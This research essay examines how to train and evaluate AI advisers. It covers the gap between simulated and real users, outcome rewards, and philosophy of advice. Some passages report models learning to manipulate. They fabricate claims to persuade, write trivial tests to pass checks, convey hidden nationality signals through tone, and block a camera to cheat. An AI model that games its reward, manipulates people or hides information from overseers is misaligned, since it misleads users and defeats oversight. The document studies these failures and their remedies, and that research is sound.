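Even a simulator trained on real messages may be good enough for one kind of conversation but fail in another. UserLM-8B, another simulator trained on WildChat, scored 62.0 on Zhou and colleagues' index, below GPT-4o's 71.2. It was supposed to play the customer but sometimes opened the conversation by introducing itself as the customer-service agent. Zhou and colleagues think such models are poor at following the detailed instructions that the role requires.

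*Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) suggests that combining simulators can partly close the gap between simulated and real users. It compared 24 simulators with real users on programming and writing tasks, and found that two with different habits, used together, came closer to the range of real behaviour than either did alone.

### Can simulated users show which adviser is better?

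A trainer may not need an accurate success rate. If simulated users inflate every adviser's success rate by 10 points, the best adviser still ranks first.

In *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) found some support for using simulated people in place of real ones. They collected 909 conversations in which 107 people got help with mathematics or writing from nine assistants and rated them. Then they had GPT-4o play those people. With a basic prompt, the simulated and human ratings had a rank correlation of 0.61 for mathematics and 0.55 for writing, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The correlations rose to 0.77 and 0.70 when the simulator also had a profile of each user, covering details such as message length and how they gave feedback. A simulated mathematics conversation cost 9 cents, compared with $5.33 for a real one.

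These results are useful, but the test favoured the simulation. GPT-4o had extracted each profile from the same real conversation that the simulation was meant to reproduce, and a trainer wouldn't have such conversations for new users. The correlations also compare averages over groups of conversations, although individuals varied widely. When two people worked on the same mathematics problem with the same assistant, one got the right answer and the other didn't in 35.3% of cases. Finally, people gave their ratings at the end of the conversation, so the ratings have all the problems of end-of-conversation ratings.

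Changing the model that simulates the user can shift an agent's score by as much as the differences a trainer may want to measure. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) tested one customer-service agent on 115 shopping tasks. The agent succeeded 67.0% of the time when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did.

They also gave 18 of the tasks to people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. With US participants, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks where it had failed all five attempts with simulated customers, and only 39.0% of the time on tasks where it had succeeded in three of five simulated attempts. Part of this gap could arise even with a perfect simulator. An agent with a true success rate of 30% on a task will fail five times in a row about 17% of the time, so it may have failed every simulated attempt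 at some tasks by chance.

The differences between groups of people are less likely to be due to chance. The agent succeeded in 50.6% of attempts by white Americans who spoke Standard American English and 39.4% of attempts by Black Americans who spoke African American Vernacular English. The simulation matched the second group's results less closely, with an average error of 20.3 points across levels of difficulty, compared with 11.7 for the first. A developer who tested only on simulated customers wouldn't have seen this disparity. Differences between the countries were smaller and could be due to chance.

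Conversations with simulated and real users also failed for different reasons. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations of each kind and blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of the simulated failures but only 24.5% of the human ones. In the human conversations, the user usually caused the failure, for example by misunderstanding the task. Training on the simulated failures would mostly teach the agent to avoid its own errors and do less to help it handle users' errors.

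### Do simulated users react to the right things?

The value of advice is a difference, so a simulated user has to change its behaviour when the advice changes, by about as much as a person would. Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, tested this with recent models. Huang took WildChat conversations in which a user had stated an opinion and the assistant had either challenged it or agreed. Simulators then wrote the user's next message. The table shows how often that message disputed what the assistant had said:

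| | After a challenge | After agreement | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real users | 20.5% | 8.2% | 12.3 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 27.1% | 27.1% | 0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.8% | 25.6% | 8.2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4% | 23.6% | 19.8 |

GPT-6 Luna argued as often when the assistant agreed with it as when the assistant challenged it. Some of its replies to challenges restated the request without openly disagreeing, and counting those as disputes would narrow the gap with real users. Claude Opus 5.5 responded to challenges roughly as people do, but it argued far too often overall. The figures for Claude Opus 5.5 come from only about 200 conversations.

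Whether the simulator, GPT-6 Luna, objected depended on whether the assistant was right. When the assistant agreed with a user's mistaken opinion, the simulator objected 58.1% of the time, even though it was playing that user. Real users objected 12.2% of the time. A model from the same family judged which opinions were mistaken, so the exact figures depend on that model's knowledge. A second judge, from another company, checked a sample of the objections and found the same pattern in the simulator.

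Real people seldom catch an adviser's confident mistakes, so a simulator whose users often catch them would make the adviser look safer than it is. A trainer couldn't discover this by knowing only how often the simulated users argue.

### What do people do with the advice?

Simulated patients can be very convincing in writing. In *Can You Spot the Virtual Patient (VP)?* (Hosseinpourkhoshkbari and Muttreja, 2026), GPT-4o played 44 patients, and readers who tried to tell its replies from real patients' replies did worse than chance. However, the real patients showed more emotional variation.

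The same model was a much less convincing guide to people's decisions. In a trial reported in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), from Oxford and elsewhere, asked 1,298 UK adults to assess medical scenarios as if they were the patient. The ten scenarios included a sudden severe headache. Participants had to choose one of five levels of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions they had in mind. Doctors had agreed on the right answers beforehand. Some participants could consult GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, a Cohere model that searches the internet. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly search engines and health websites.

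The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models, and later had GPT-4o play the participants in 300 conversations:

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | below 34.5% | below 44.2% |
| Simulated patients using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |

People who used the models chose the right level of care about as often as the control group, but they were worse at naming a relevant condition. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high.

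The conversations broke down partly because people often left out important symptoms. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the opening message gave only part of the necessary information, and in nine of those 16 the person never supplied the rest. Two people described the same dangerous headache to GPT-4o in similar words, but only one mentioned that it had come on suddenly. The model told that person to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

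People also often left out relevant conditions that the models had suggested. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, but at most about a third of the final answers included one. The models typically suggested two or three conditions, only 34% of which were relevant, and people were hardly better than chance at picking the right ones.

The simulated patients avoided much of this, but they also varied much less than real people. In 26 of the 30 combinations of scenario and model, the ten simulated patients, all copies of GPT-4o with the same instructions, either all chose the right level of care or all chose wrongly.

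The simulation also didn't show which scenarios people would find hard. In scenarios where simulated patients scored 30 points higher at choosing the level of care, real people scored only about 6 to 10 points higher, and those estimates were imprecise. Simulated patients' success at naming conditions had no relationship to real people's. Training an adviser on these simulated patients would have rewarded conversations that left real people with the wrong answer.

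The models in the trial date from 2024, and a newer chatbot might ask about the symptoms that participants left out. Participants were also role-playing, so someone with a real headache might have described it more fully. But the comparison with simulated patients is fair because they were playing the same role.

Evidence on decisions with real consequences is scarcer. Huang cites Liang Chen's *Simulated customers never walk away* (2026), which compared simulated customers with actual purchases and found that the simulations understate the differences between groups of real customers. But Kirk and colleagues (2026), also cited by Huang, found similar effects in real participants and their simulated twins.

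### What happens to them afterwards?

Suppose a simulator does predict who will see a doctor. It still has to predict whether the visit helps. In the invented doctor example, 40% of people go without advice. Add a vague version of the advice that persuades only half of people to go, and compare two faulty simulators with reality:

| | Go after clear advice | Go after vague advice | Effect of a visit | Value of clear advice | Value of vague advice |
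|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | 70% | 50% | 6 points | 1.8 points | 0.6 points |
| Patients too cooperative | 95% | 95% | 6 points | 3.3 points | 3.3 points |
| Visits too effective | 70% | 50% | 12 points | 3.6 points | 1.2 points |

If simulated patients do whatever they hear, the two versions look equally good, so training would not favor the clear one. If the simulation exaggerates the effect of a visit, the clear version still scores higher, but the results would mislead a trainer deciding whether to recommend a visit or a week's rest.

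Making simulated conversations more realistic doesn't correct errors in judging the result of the advice. In programming and customer service, a computer can check the result when the conversation ends. Hindsight simulation could do something similar in its online shop, but training an AI to give health or career advice requires a model of how people's lives turn out. A language model's guesses may reflect which stories people choose to write down, and a model built from medical records inherits their confounding.

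A trainer could check a simulator against a completed randomised trial by simulating both groups, without letting the model see the published results, and comparing the simulated effect with the real one. In the UK trial of GPT-4o, for instance, personal advice did no more for people's well-being after two to three weeks than a chat about hobbies, so a simulator in which the advice made people much happier than the chat did would fail. Bean and colleagues ran this kind of check on decisions about hypothetical illnesses, and the simulated patients failed. None of these studies tried it with people's later health, income or well-being.

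## What does an adviser learn when it is rewarded for results?

Even if a trainer could see how everyone fared after getting advice, and how similar people fared without it, the adviser would still learn to improve whatever the trainer measures, by any means that works. It could inform people better, but it could also persuade them more forcefully, change what they want, or steer them towards options whose benefits are easy to measure.

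Take an invented operation that reduces every patient's pain by 6 points on a scale the hospital records. It also brings a burden, such as lasting fatigue, that nobody records. For half the patients the burden is worth 2 points, and for the other half 10. After candid advice, only the first half accept the operation. The adviser could instead press everyone to accept:

| | Who accepts | Measured gain per patient | True gain per patient |
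|---|---|---|---|
| Candid advice | First half | 3 | 2 |
| Pressure | Everyone | 6 | 0 |

Under pressure, the first half gain 4 points each and the second half lose 4, so the true gain disappears while the reward doubles. A randomised trial would correctly show that pressure doubles the pain relief, but it too would miss the burden.

The same reward could lead the adviser to steer patients away from a better treatment. Suppose physiotherapy reduces pain by 2 points and also improves mobility, which nobody measures, by an amount worth another 5. Physiotherapy is then worth 7 points to every patient and the operation at most 4, but the adviser earns three times as much reward when a patient has the operation.

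### Persuading harder

In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to persuade and counted the claims the models made up. The main task used criminal trials held in London between 1674 and 1913. One model played a prosecutor with a fixed list of evidence, another played a juror, and the prosecutor's reward was the rise in the juror's stated probability of conviction.

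For jurors who started at 10%, the average increase produced by the smallest model grew from 49 to 86 percentage points with training. Fabricated claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. The fabrication carried over to tasks the models hadn't trained on, including one in which a nutritionist advises a patient.

Honest methods such as logical argument also swayed the jurors, but the reward didn't favour these methods over fabrication. Some of the fabrication was unintentional, since the models became worse at recognising their own false claims. The best remedy combined instructions on acceptable tactics, honest examples and a penalty for misleading tactics. Teaching models to detect fabrications didn't reliably make them more honest.

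The same language model played the jurors and judged which claims were false. Also, the reward was for changing a belief, not for a good result. In the operation example, though, the two rewards have the same effect, because every extra acceptance raises the measured gain.

### Changing what the person wants

The hospital could start measuring the burden by asking patients afterwards how much it bothers them. The adviser would then earn 0 for pressuring patients and 2 for advising them candidly. But if it convinced the second half that fatigue is minor, so that they too rated the burden at 2, it would earn 4 for every patient. If those patients sincerely feel that way, it is hard to say whether the adviser has helped or manipulated them.

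In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) describe Alice, who asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. An assistant that maximises her future satisfaction may learn to soothe her worries about her health instead of improving her diet. Alice would end up content with an outcome that might have horrified her when she first asked for help.

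In another of their examples, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, so he scores the first one −100. But seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he scores each later one +100. Over three or more steps, a system that maximises the total of the ratings Bob gives at each step will always show him conspiracy theories.

Judging everything by Bob's original wishes would prevent this, but it would also keep him a conspiracy theorist if he had started as one. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding which wishes count. Each either rewards some influence that seems wrong or is so cautious that doing nothing is often the only acceptable option. The numbers in Bob's case can't determine which wishes should count, because the same numbers could describe someone who dreads exercise and comes to love it.

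### Predictions that change what they predict

Forecasts can affect the results they predict, so an adviser rewarded for accuracy may still have a stake in how things turn out. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) give the example of a bank that predicts a high risk of default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. They call predictions that influence what they predict "performative".

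One of their mathematical examples uses invented numbers to show how this affects an adviser. Without a forecast, the stronger half of new businesses have a 70% chance of surviving and the weaker half have a 30% chance. Hearing a forecast encourages owners if it is above 50% and discourages them if it is below, which raises or lowers the true chance by a fifth of the forecast's distance from 50%. Telling the owner of a weaker business "30%" therefore lowers its chance to 26%.

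| Forecaster | Forecast for weaker businesses | Share that survive | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on old records | 30% | 26% | 0.194 |
| Retrained until nothing changes | 25% | 25% | 0.188 |
| Trained for the lowest error | 16.7% | 23.3% | 0.183 |

Perdomo and colleagues call a forecaster stable when its forecasts come true, as the forecast of 25% does. But a forecaster that exaggerates has the lowest error, because it pushes results closer to certainty, where they are easier to predict. The exaggeration helps stronger businesses as much as it hurts weaker ones, so the total number of survivors stays the same. Even so, an adviser rewarded for accuracy would learn to discourage the owners who were already struggling.

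In *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) describe two ways to predict well: learning how the world is and steering it somewhere more predictable. They compare a stable forecaster to an echo chamber, because the data it sees never contradict it. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) proves that accurate forecasts are always possible, even when they influence the outcome, but shows that they are often undesirable.

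In medicine, a forecast can harm patients in a way that makes the forecast look more accurate. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer. It treats only those with the best predicted survival, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withdraws the treatment from the patients it helps most.

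Suppose, using invented numbers, that 70% of patients with slow-growing tumours survive six months with or without radiotherapy, while for fast-growing tumours the figure is 40% with it and 20% without. Under the new policy, patients with fast-growing tumours go untreated, so their survival rate falls from 40% to 20%. The model then looks more accurate because more of the patients it expected to die have died. If the groups are equally large, the chance that it ranks a random survivor above a random non-survivor, counting ties as half, rises from 65% to 75%.

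A model can also look less accurate because it helped. If doctors give preventive drugs to patients with a high predicted risk of a heart attack, fewer of those patients have one, so the predictions seem too high. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in the setting they study, a model hasn't changed any results if its predicted risks match the actual rates both before and after doctors start using it. They recommend judging such models by their effect on treatment and patients' health.

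### Scoring forecasts that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, try to remove the incentive to steer by scoring only the answers that nobody sees. Their counterfactual oracle is an AI that does nothing but answer questions. Occasionally, at random, the system hides the answer from everyone, waits for the result and scores the answer automatically. When people do get to read the answer, the oracle gets no reward:

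R = I × S(F, o)

Here, I is 1 if the answer stays hidden and 0 otherwise, F is the result, o is the oracle's answer, and S is a scoring rule under which an honest forecast scores best. The oracle therefore has no reason to influence readers, and earns the most reward by predicting what will happen if nobody reads its answer.

Armstrong and O'Rourke trained an AI oracle to forecast the profits of fictional companies. When investors could read the forecast, a company earned 70% of what it would have earned otherwise, plus 60% of the forecast. For a company that would have earned 6, the trained oracle forecasts 6, and the company then earns 7.8. An oracle scored on its published forecasts could forecast 10.5 and be exactly right, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5.

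A forecast that turns out wrong because people acted on it can be useful. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want a forecast that they can prevent from coming true.

To reward advice, a trainer needs to compare the result with the advice to the result without it, and the method supplies only the second. Armstrong and O'Rourke note that an oracle's forecast of whether a treatment will work is useful only if someone actually tests the treatment when the forecast is hidden. The hospital would have to operate on some patients without telling them the forecast, which amounts to running a trial. A forecast of pain would still leave out the burden. The method also fails if people ask a second oracle the same question when the first one's answer is hidden, as someone with several chatbots on their phone probably would.

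### Ignoring effects that pass through the person

A trainer could instead leave some effects of the advice out of the reward. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) call part of the world "delicate" if it is easy to manipulate and we find it hard to say what we want for it, such as someone's political beliefs. The trainer works out how the delicate part would have developed under a harmless default action, then scores the agent's real action as if the delicate part had developed that way.

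In one example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns a reward of 1 and the short route earns 10, but a person standing beside a river blocks the short route. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and collects 10. The path-specific agent scores its plans as if the person would still be in the way after a push, so it gains nothing by pushing and takes the long route. If the person falls in by accident, the agent takes the short route and has no incentive to rescue them.

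Farquhar and colleagues also tested the method in a simulation where users come to like whatever a recommender shows them. The method slowed the drift in users' preferences with little loss of accuracy, but it couldn't stop the drift, since even random recommendations caused some.

The hospital could treat patients' attitudes to the burden as delicate. If a patient rated it at 10 before the conversation, the trainer would keep counting it as 10, and the adviser would earn no reward for persuading the patient to change that rating. But the adviser would also get no credit if the patient changed their mind for a good reason, such as learning what the fatigue is like.

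Beliefs are harder to handle because honest information and pressure both work by changing them. If the trainer holds a patient's beliefs at what they would have been without the advice, neither kind of advice earns any reward, because neither changes the decision. To tell them apart, the trainer needs a model of how patients respond to true and exaggerated claims. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that experiments alone can't identify these path-specific effects beyond a single time step.

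### Rewarding an overseer's forecast

Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA) rewards each step with the sum of its immediate reward and an overseer's estimate of how much it improves future prospects (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, *MONA*, 2025). Later results don't count towards the reward for that step. Ordinary reinforcement learning would reinforce setting up a trick that brings reward three steps later, but under MONA the setup gains nothing unless the overseer approves of it. Hindsight feedback does the opposite by showing raters a result before they judge.

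In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then the program itself. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were trivial to pass. With MONA, it earned less reward but wrote better programs, as judged by a separate set of tests.

In another experiment, a model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the summary alone. Farquhar and colleagues had constructed the data so that nationality predicted the correct decision perfectly. Unlike the model trained with MONA, the model with ordinary training learned to convey nationality through its tone, describing an English applicant's finances less favourably than those of an otherwise identical Welsh one.

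The third experiment was a simple grid game in which an agent could block a camera and score twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports that, in the published data for one version, the agent cheated in 91.5% of games after ordinary training and in none with MONA.

In another test on the loan task, the one that matters most for advice, Farquhar and colleagues replaced the overseer's judgment with a simulated result. They had a fixed copy of a model make the loan decision from the summary, and rewarded the summary according to how good that decision was. The hidden signals came back, which shows that a trainer who bases approval on simulated outcomes can bring back the behaviour that MONA is meant to prevent.

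MONA gives up benefits that the overseer can't foresee. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played and which looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. They prove that if the overseer values each step by how well an expert could carry on from there, the trained agent does at least as well as the expert. Ordinary training can go further. They considered MONA probably unnecessary for the AI systems of early 2025.

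The overseer also has to be good enough to learn from. Heath replaced the perfect overseer in the grid game with a trained model. The agent no longer cheated, but in the best run it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% in the published data. Heath's runs had at most 3,072 training steps, while the original had about a million, so the agent may have needed more training.

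For the operation, an overseer who knew about the burden would forecast a loss of 4 points for a patient in the second half. Pressing that patient to accept would then lower the reward, even if the operation would have eased the pain. Forecasts have an advantage over measured results here because they can include things that nobody records. But an overseer who overlooked the burden would forecast a gain of 6 points, and later complaints would not correct the reward.

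MONA also can't prevent manipulation within a single step, and Farquhar and colleagues say it doesn't solve flattery. One exaggerated sentence may persuade a patient to accept an operation, and could also mislead the overseer.

### Paying human advisers by results

Economists have long studied how to pay people whose work the employer can't fully observe. According to the popular background to the economics Nobel Prize (2016), the central result is the informativeness principle, which Bengt Holmström and Steven Shavell published independently in 1979. Under this principle, pay should depend on every outcome that can provide information about what the person did.

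Rewarding results can mean rewarding outcomes the person can't affect. When oil prices rise, nearly all oil companies do well whoever runs them, so comparing a chief executive with rivals separates skill from luck. Bonuses often ignore this comparison, according to Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings' *Bengt Holmström and the Black Box of the Firm*. Similarly, comparing people who got advice with people who didn't separates the effect of the advice from luck.

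Pay by results also shifts risk onto the adviser. In the earlier doctor example, good advice raised the share of people who did well from 92.4% to 94.2%. An adviser who gets £1,000 for each good result therefore earns £18 more per client, on average, by giving the advice. With 100 clients that comes to £1,800, but the total also varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about £2,300. A cautious adviser would want a higher fee to accept that risk, or would avoid frail clients. A language model doesn't depend on the income, so the same luck mainly means that the trainer needs more data.

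Rewarding accurate forecasts creates a different problem when the forecast determines the decision. *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (2012) describes a model by Chen and Kash in which an expert predicts the result of each option, but the employer sees only the result of the option it chooses.

Suppose treatment A works 60% of the time and treatment B works 10% of the time. If an expert forecasts both rates honestly, the hospital chooses A, and the forecast has an expected squared error of 0.24. If the expert instead says that A works only 5% of the time, the hospital chooses B, the expected error falls to 0.09, and nobody checks the claim about A. The hospital can remove this incentive to lie by sometimes choosing the other treatment at random and giving those results more weight, as in importance weighting.

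An adviser usually has several tasks, and some are easier to measure than others. Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that paying for one task draws effort away from the rest. In the operation example, a reward for pain relief gives the adviser no reason to find out how each patient would cope with the burden.

The informativeness principle suggests measuring the burden too, but a partial measurement may not be enough. If a questionnaire measures half of the burden, candid advice earns 2.5 points per patient and pressure still earns 3. Candid advice earns more only when the questionnaire measures over 60% of the burden.

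In Holmström and Milgrom's analysis, a fixed salary can be the better choice when an important task is very hard to measure. A human adviser on a salary may still work hard because they care about their patients or their own reputation. But a model learns nothing from a fixed reward, so its trainer still has to find something to score.

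## Can advice be good whatever its result?

A trainer who can't reward the result of advice could try to score the advice itself. That makes sense only if advice can be good or bad regardless of its result. Most people accept this in principle, since a sensible bet can lose, but they have trouble applying it once they know the result.

### Outcome bias

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, gave 20 students descriptions of 15 medical decisions and asked them to rate the thinking behind each, from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a man of 55 had chest pain that kept him from working. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His doctor chose to operate. The students rated this decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man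 died, although nothing else in the description differed.

Baron and Hershey asked eight of the students whether the outcome should have affected their ratings. Seven said no and one was unsure. Four of the eight believed they had ignored the outcome, but all four had given higher ratings on average when it was good.

The students may have suspected that a real doctor knew more than the description mentioned. To rule this out, another experiment used gambles that depended on a fair roulette wheel. A man who gave up a guaranteed $200 for an 80% chance of $300 got an average rating of 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost, on a scale from −30 to 30. If he took the $200 instead, people thought better of his decision when they learned that the gamble would have lost.

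In a third experiment, the patient couldn't decide and asked the doctor for advice. The doctor knew that the patient would follow it, and somebody else performed the operation. Participants still rated the doctor's decision and future competence higher after a good result. The effect on competence was small, about 3 points out of 100, but it appeared even among people who said that the result shouldn't count.

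Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the bypass case with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version. Participants rated the doctor's decision 1.81 on average after a success and 0.45 after a failure, a larger gap than in the original. Only 44 participants said the result shouldn't count, and they showed the bias too. Most of the others thought it should count, unlike the students in 1988. The study tested a single scenario, and it is the only replication listed in FORRT's *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, an entry in a register of repeated studies.

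### When a result is fair evidence

Judging a decision by its result is sometimes reasonable. Baron and Hershey point out that we can learn something from a result about what the decision-maker knew. If all we know is that a space shuttle has exploded, we can reasonably suspect that somebody decided badly.

Suppose half of all advisers are careful and have bad results 4% of the time, while the other half are careless and have them 10% of the time. After one bad result, the chance that an unknown adviser is careless rises from 50% to 71%. After one good result instead, it falls only from 50% to 48%, because careless advisers usually have good results too. But if we can see everything the adviser knew and how they reasoned, we learn nothing more about their care from the result. When people still give weight to the result in that case, they show outcome bias.

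Results can also correct beliefs about the odds, which matters when similar decisions come up again. In Baron and Hershey's last experiment, 111 students each read about a classmate who chose between two decks of cards. A red card won $20 for both the student and the classmate. One deck was half red, and nobody knew the proportion in the other. In one version, the classmate drew from the unknown deck and then switched to the half-red one.

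Switching was sensible after drawing a black card but a mistake after drawing a red one, which suggested that the unknown deck had more red cards than black. Yet luck led the students to trust the worse decision-maker. When the classmate won both times, 13 students became more willing to let them choose again and one became less willing. When the classmate lost both times, three became more willing and 12 became less willing.

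### The best advice given the facts, or given the evidence

If luck shouldn't count, we need a standard for advice other than its result. The obvious one is to recommend whatever is in fact best, but a case devised by the philosopher Frank Jackson shows why that doesn't work. Jill is a doctor whose patient, John, has a minor skin complaint. Drug A will very probably relieve it without curing it completely. One of drugs B and C will cure it completely and the other will kill him, but Jill can't find out which is which. *“Ought” and the Perspective of the Agent* (Kiesewetter, 2011) discusses the case at length.

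Suppose a complete cure is worth 10, relief is worth 8 and death is worth −1,000. Treating the relief from A as certain, for simplicity, gives:

| | If B is the cure | If C is the cure | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Drug B | 10 | −1,000 | −495 |
| Drug C | −1,000 | 10 | −495 |

Given all the facts, the best drug is either B or C, so Jill knows it isn't A. Yet A is clearly what she should prescribe. Her decision can be right even though she knows in advance that one of the other drugs would turn out better.

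Objectivists, such as G. E. Moore, think that what we ought to do depends on all the facts. They can reply that Jill ought to give the drug that cures, but that nobody could blame her for choosing A. Kiesewetter objects that this leaves Jill without guidance. If she sincerely believes that she ought not to give A, and acts on that belief, she has to gamble with John's life to cure a rash.

Kiesewetter is a perspectivist: he thinks that what we ought to do depends on our evidence. Fox goes further and argues that objectivism can never correctly guide action, but *Perspectivism and the Argument from Guidance* defends objectivists on this point. Utilitarianism is the theory that we should do whatever brings the most good overall, and Feldman argues that using expected values doesn't answer the complaint that it is impractical.

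Advice also raises the question of whose evidence matters. Suppose a colleague knows that C is the cure. The only good advice is "Give C", but on Jill's present evidence she should give A. Kiesewetter resolves this by arguing that what Jill ought to do depends on the evidence she will have when she acts. By then the colleague will have told her about C, so the advice is true. This fits how people ask for advice, since they usually want something better than a report of what they already have reason to do.

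Jill should give A if the colleague can't reach her in time or if she has good reason to distrust the colleague. With the numbers in the table, C is the better choice only if she is more than 99.8% sure of the colleague's claim. The colleague may therefore know the truth and still be unable to give Jill advice that she should follow. But if Jill's distrust is unreasonable, Kiesewetter holds that she ought to give C, because the evidence was available to her and she failed to use it.

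This standard doesn't excuse willful ignorance. Kiesewetter rejects a version of it based on what people actually believe, since someone could then escape an obligation by refusing to believe an inconvenient truth. An adviser who ignores half of what a patient reports can't defend the advice on the grounds that it suited the other half.

### What information is worth

Jill might do better to find out more before prescribing anything. Decision theorists measure the value of information as the expected result of the best decision with it, minus the expected result of the best decision without it. If a test could tell Jill for certain which drug is the cure, she could expect 10 instead of 8, so the test would be worth 2.

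A test that is right 99% of the time would be worth nothing to her. If she followed it, her expected result would be 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 1,000, or −0.1, so she would do better to ignore it and prescribe A. With a test that is right 99.9% of the time, her expected result would be 8.99. That is 0.99 more than she could expect from prescribing A, so the test is worth 0.99. On this account, information that can't change the decision has no value, however accurate it is.

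People find this hard to accept. Baron and Hershey described a woman with a 5% chance of cancer who had agreed with her doctor to start treatment only if the chance reached 20%. An X-ray would detect 80% of cancers but also give a false alarm in 20% of healthy women. Of 1,000 such women, 40 with cancer and 190 without it would test positive. The chance of cancer after a positive X-ray would therefore be 40 in 230, or about 17%. That is below the 20% threshold, so neither result would justify treatment.

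| Rating of the doctor's decision (−30 to 30) | Woman had cancer | Woman had no cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered the useless X-ray | 11.2 | 16.8 |
| Ordered no X-ray | −9.3 | −1.0 |

Participants much preferred the doctor who ordered the costly, pointless test, whether or not the woman had cancer. Rating advisers on how thorough they seem would probably reward the same mistake.

The value of information depends on the person's goals and options. In the early 1950s, the statistician David Blackwell showed that one source of information is better than another for everybody exactly when the second is a garbled version of the first, meaning that someone could produce it by randomly blurring the first source's reports or merging some of them. An adviser who turns a detailed forecast into "probably fine" has garbled it, and nobody who uses information perfectly can do better with the shorter version.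 For many pairs of sources, neither is a garbled version of the other. One test may miss fewer cancers while another gives fewer false alarms, and which is better depends on how bad each error is for the patient.

Blackwell's result is that a person who makes ideal use of information can't expect to lose by getting more of it for free, since they can always ignore it. Real people don't always use information ideally, so more of it can leave them worse off. The Kenyan business owners could ignore their adviser's unsuitable suggestions, but the weaker half still did worse with the adviser than without it. An adviser who goes by Blackwell's result alone would tell everyone everything, including people who would be worse off for hearing it.

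### Professor Procrastinate

Jill's problem is uncertainty about the drugs. Sometimes the facts are clear and the difficulty is how the person advised will behave. The standard example is Professor Procrastinate, who gets a request to comment on a student's paper before a job talk. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) traces the first version to Holly Smith in 1978, and Jackson and Robert Pargetter discussed it in 1986. With invented values, the possibilities are:

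| What the professor does | What the student gets | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees and writes the comments | A first-rate job | 10 |
| Declines, so that someone else comments | A second-rate job | 6 |
| Agrees and never writes them | No job | 0 |

The professor can write the comments, but if she agrees to, she will put off writing them until it is too late. Possibilists hold that she ought to agree, because the best thing she can do is agree and then write them. Actualists, including Jackson and Pargetter, hold that she ought to decline, because declining would actually lead to a better outcome.

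The main objection to possibilism is that someone who does only part of what it requires can bring about the worst result. If the professor agrees, as possibilists think she should, but doesn't write, the student gets no job. In a harsher version, the student then dies by suicide. Possibilists answer that the professor has an unconditional duty to agree and write, and a second duty to decline if she isn't going to write.

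Another objection is that a friend who knows the professor well should surely tell her to decline, which suggests that she ought to decline. Fred Feldman, a possibilist, accepts that the friend should tell her this but denies that she ought to decline. The friend also has to do the best they can, and sometimes that means giving false advice. Feldman's example is a contrary child who always does the opposite of what he is told. If hundreds of lives depend on the child turning right, we shouldn't tell him to turn right.

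Actualism seems to let people off too easily, since the professor escapes a duty by being unreliable. It can also give a person duties that she can't fulfil together. Declining is better than what would happen if the professor agreed, so she ought to decline. Agreeing and then writing is better still, so she ought to do that too. In a passage quoted in *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009), Jackson and Pargetter reply that she can do everything she ought. If she agreed and wrote, it would no longer be true that she wouldn't write, so the reason for declining would disappear.

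*The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009) distinguishes how to judge options from which options to compare, and says the right comparison depends on exactly which question one wants answered. "Should I agree?" and "What is the best I could do?" can therefore have different answers, so an adviser needs to know which one the person is asking.

Timmerman defends a middle view with two senses of "ought", one that ignores a person's failings and a practical one that takes them into account. In the practical sense, it can be true that someone ought to do a wrong act now to prevent a worse one later. Other philosophers count an act as an option only if the person could bring it about by what she wants or intends now. On their view, writing is an option for the professor if a firm plan made today would get her to write, but not if she would put it off whatever she planned today.

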